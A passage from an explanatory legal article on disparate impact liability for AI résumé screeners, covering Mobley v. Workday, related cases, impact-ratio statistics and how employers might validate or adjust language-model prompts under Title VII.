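- **Plaintiffs must offer an equally good alternative.** It would have to reduce the disparity and serve the employer's purposes just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable", the employer would win.

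Under this interpretation, a disparity matters only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. The office drew on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act.

The argument is weakest in its fit with *Griggs* and the 1991 Act. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The office acknowledged this but said the facts showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It also listed high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although *Griggs* struck down such a requirement. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, but a presumption in the employer's favor would shift much of that burden to the plaintiff.

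The office's concern about race-based decisions is more substantial, because an employer watching its impact ratios has an incentive to change them. But in its solution, the office treats a neutral policy as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to alter the racial balance, and also infers discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An employer could therefore be accused of discrimination either for adopting the alternative because of its smaller impact or for refusing it.

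The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a school admissions case that could affect employers if the Court rules on neutral policies chosen for their racial effects.

### What has not changed

Courts do not have to follow either the opinion or the Guidelines, so rescinding the Guidelines would remove an influential reference without changing the legal test. The Labor Department has its own copy of the Guidelines, which an EEOC rescission would not repeal. State laws on discriminatory effects also remain in force.

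The Office of Legal Counsel said the opinion does not address disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). Age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. This matters for *Mobley*, where the age claim has advanced further than the others.

An employer that stops calculating impact ratios because the EEOC has lost interest in them therefore takes a risk. A private plaintiff could later calculate the same ratios from the employer's records, and the employer would have missed the chance to fix any problem early.

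### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

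The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting him that April. In July, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

Workday argued that these laws did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that they could. Federal law's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject candidates, a job employers traditionally do themselves. Lin reasoned that it made no difference whether software or a person did that job.

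Lin also asked Workday to consider a vendor whose tool secretly rejected everyone who had attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable in that case unless agents could be.

The evidence of a disparity was thin at this stage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and on his allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. That was enough for a complaint, which only has to be plausible.

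It would not be enough at trial. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)), or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get no offers from 100 applications. But applicants are not equally suited to the jobs they apply for, and software that scores a résumé low once will probably do so again. Even a very unlikely run of rejections does not show how other groups fared.

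#### One tool, many employers

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants must opt into. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have been denied employment recommendations through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The applicants sought different jobs with different employers, but Lin found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)).

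This standard is easy to meet, and Lin postponed the harder questions. In July 2025 she included in the collective applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore was separate and used different algorithms, but Lin said those differences were better considered later, when the company could ask her to break up the collective.

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA (HR Dive). Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that applicants cannot. Bussing thought the order had changed little in practice (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

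Three more plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the case now includes the following claims.

| Basis of the claim | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Race (black applicants) | Title VII | Yes |
| Sex | Title VII | Yes |
| Age | ADEA | Yes |
| Disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | No |

Lin allowed the California claims in June 2026 because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin also kept a disability claim alleging that screening tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

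#### The statistical evidence

The plaintiffs asked Lin in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments.

Workday says that the plaintiffs are challenging three features made by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn on each feature and how to configure it. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. The company also says that for most members of the collective, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

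According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the company had to hand over does not include it. The expert also declined to say whether the software caused a disparity. If that account is accurate, the age claim has no direct statistical support yet.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most applications are unsuccessful at any employer and the people who gave these accounts had joined a lawsuit about being rejected.

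Comparing the two sets of employers could be very informative if the plaintiffs had selection rates by group. Suppose the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.90 at employers without the feature and 0.75 at employers with it, for similar jobs. That would suggest the feature made the disparity worse, although the employers that chose to use it might differ in other ways. Comparing the same employers before and after they turned it on would be better. A single ratio for all jobs nationwide would be much less useful.

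Workday's own tests might help answer the question, but the plaintiffs cannot see them because the court held, in a ruling reported in June 2026, that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. The court ordered Workday to produce workforce reports and documents related to federal contracting, which it considered relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Companies therefore have a reason to test through their lawyers, but they may have to give up the privilege to use good results in their defense.

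Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Her decision could show how courts will treat a language model that many employers use with their own prompts. A vendor could argue that each employer's prompts create a different selection procedure. Plaintiffs could respond by running the same résumés through the model with a sample of those prompts. If the same group did worse with nearly all of them, the shared model would be the most likely cause.

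### Other cases

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. The ACLU represented a deaf Indigenous Intuit employee who had applied for a promotion. She asked for human captioning in a HireVue video interview but did not get it, according to the complaint, and later received feedback advising her to practice "active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in that interview.

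This complaint depends much less on selection rates than *Mobley* does. An employer must provide reasonable accommodations to an individual with a disability, even if deaf applicants as a group pass as often as everyone else. An impact ratio would also be hard to calculate because few employers interview enough deaf candidates.

Other plaintiffs have brought claims that don't require proving a group difference. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and similar California laws. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that applicants should be able to see them and correct errors. Eightfold disputes the allegations. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a generative language model's scores had an adverse impact on real applicants.

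### Can an employer justify a prompt?

If plaintiffs prove that a language-model screener has an adverse impact, the employer will have to show that its scores are job-related. The easiest evidence to produce is a rubric based on a careful study of the job. An expert can confirm, for instance, that an accounts clerk needs each skill it lists. But a sound rubric doesn't show that the scores are job-related, because the model may not apply it correctly. Grok 3 gave a fraud executive's résumé the same score as a human resources manager's when the job was in human resources.

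Stronger evidence would show that people with higher scores do better work. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and performance, an employer needs data on about 194 employees. It needs more if it hired only people with high scores, because their scores vary less. A company that hires 50 clerks a year would need about four years to collect this data, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

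With a language model, an employer can take a shortcut by scoring its current clerks' original applications and comparing the scores with performance ratings it already has. It can repeat this whenever the prompt or model changes. The results would not show how rejected applicants would have performed, but they would be much better evidence than a vendor's assurance.

Under the looser standard proposed by the Office of Legal Counsel, a sensible rubric might be enough to justify the screening. A penalty for certain names would be harder to classify. The employer could not justify it even under that standard, because it has no plausible connection to the job. But if nobody at the company knew about the penalty, it would be weak evidence of intentional discrimination, which the office thinks the inquiry is meant to detect.

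### Is a reworded prompt a less discriminatory alternative?

Even if a screen is job-related, plaintiffs can still win by identifying an alternative with less adverse impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing, so an employer could hardly object to the expense. But plaintiffs would have difficulty proving that the new prompt has less adverse impact and works as well.

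A higher ratio alone would not qualify a more generous prompt, such as prompt C in the earlier example with 200 candidates. The employer would have to interview many more people, and the improvement would disappear if it raised its cutoff to keep the number of interviews the same.

A prompt that reduces the gap between the groups' scores is a better option. Suppose the original prompt produces a gap of 0.3 standard deviations and passes 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76. A new prompt gives less weight to unbroken employment and reduces the gap to 0.1 standard deviations. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer interviews as many people as before, about 46% of men and 42% of women will pass, raising the ratio to 0.91.

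The plaintiffs would still have to show that the new prompt picks good employees as well as the original, which requires the same performance data that the employer needs. That data is scarce, so whichever side has to prove the point is at a serious disadvantage. The plaintiffs should also test the new prompt on different applicants from those they used to choose it. All of this requires the original prompt, the applications and access to the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

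Adding random noise to the scores would also raise the ratio in this example, at no cost. But it would make the screen worse at identifying suitable candidates, so it would not be an equally effective alternative.

### Why a balanced final list is not a defense

The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer cannot defend a biased screen by showing that later steps made up for it. A Connecticut agency required employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for permanent promotion to supervisor. The test had an adverse impact on black candidates, but the agency then promoted them at a higher rate than white candidates.

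| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The Court held that the black employees who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other black candidates did nothing for those the test had excluded. The employer could defend the test as job-related, but not by pointing to the final promotion totals.

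The same reasoning applies to a language model that screens résumés before a human interview. If the model passes black applicants at 0.68 times the rate for white applicants, the people it rejects may have a claim even if recruiters later hire equal shares of each group. The agencies' "bottom line" policy does not protect an employer from these lawsuits. An employer should therefore calculate an impact ratio for both the screen and the whole process.

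### When fixing the numbers becomes discrimination

An employer can also break the law by responding wrongly to a low ratio. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of two promotion exams for firefighters because too few minority candidates had done well. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ratios were 0.54 and 0.34, far below the four-fifths threshold.

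The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case before taking this kind of action. A large statistical disparity was not enough, because the city could still have defended the exams as job-related and had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative.

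The legal risk of a change therefore depends partly on its timing. The Court said that employers may consider how to design a test fairly for everyone before they give it. An employer takes relatively little risk if it tests several prompts on past applications, removes a criterion that does not predict performance, and uses the new prompt for everyone in the next round of hiring. It takes a much greater risk if it scores the current applicants and then replaces the results with those from another prompt because it dislikes the racial breakdown.

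Language models make the riskier course unusually easy. New Haven would have had to write and hold another exam, but an employer can rescore 1,000 résumés in minutes. If the scores vary enough between runs, the employer could run the same screen ten times with the same prompt and keep the run with the highest impact ratio. Although the model would have treated everyone alike in each run, the employer would have chosen among the results by race or sex.

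The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* also prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a language model's score counts as such a test, an employer could not add two points to every woman's score, even if the employer had measured a two-point penalty against women and wanted to cancel it. Telling the model to be more lenient with women would raise the same problem. Removing names from every résumé would not, because the same rule would apply to everyone.

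The legal status of Barach's audit of individual decisions is less clear. Using it to find decisions for a person to review seems defensible if the reviewer applies the same criteria to everyone. Automatically reversing each flagged decision would be much riskier, because the employer would be changing individual results on the basis of race or sex, even if it meant to undo discrimination by the model. In Barach's test, most of the people affected by such reversals would have lost a passing result.
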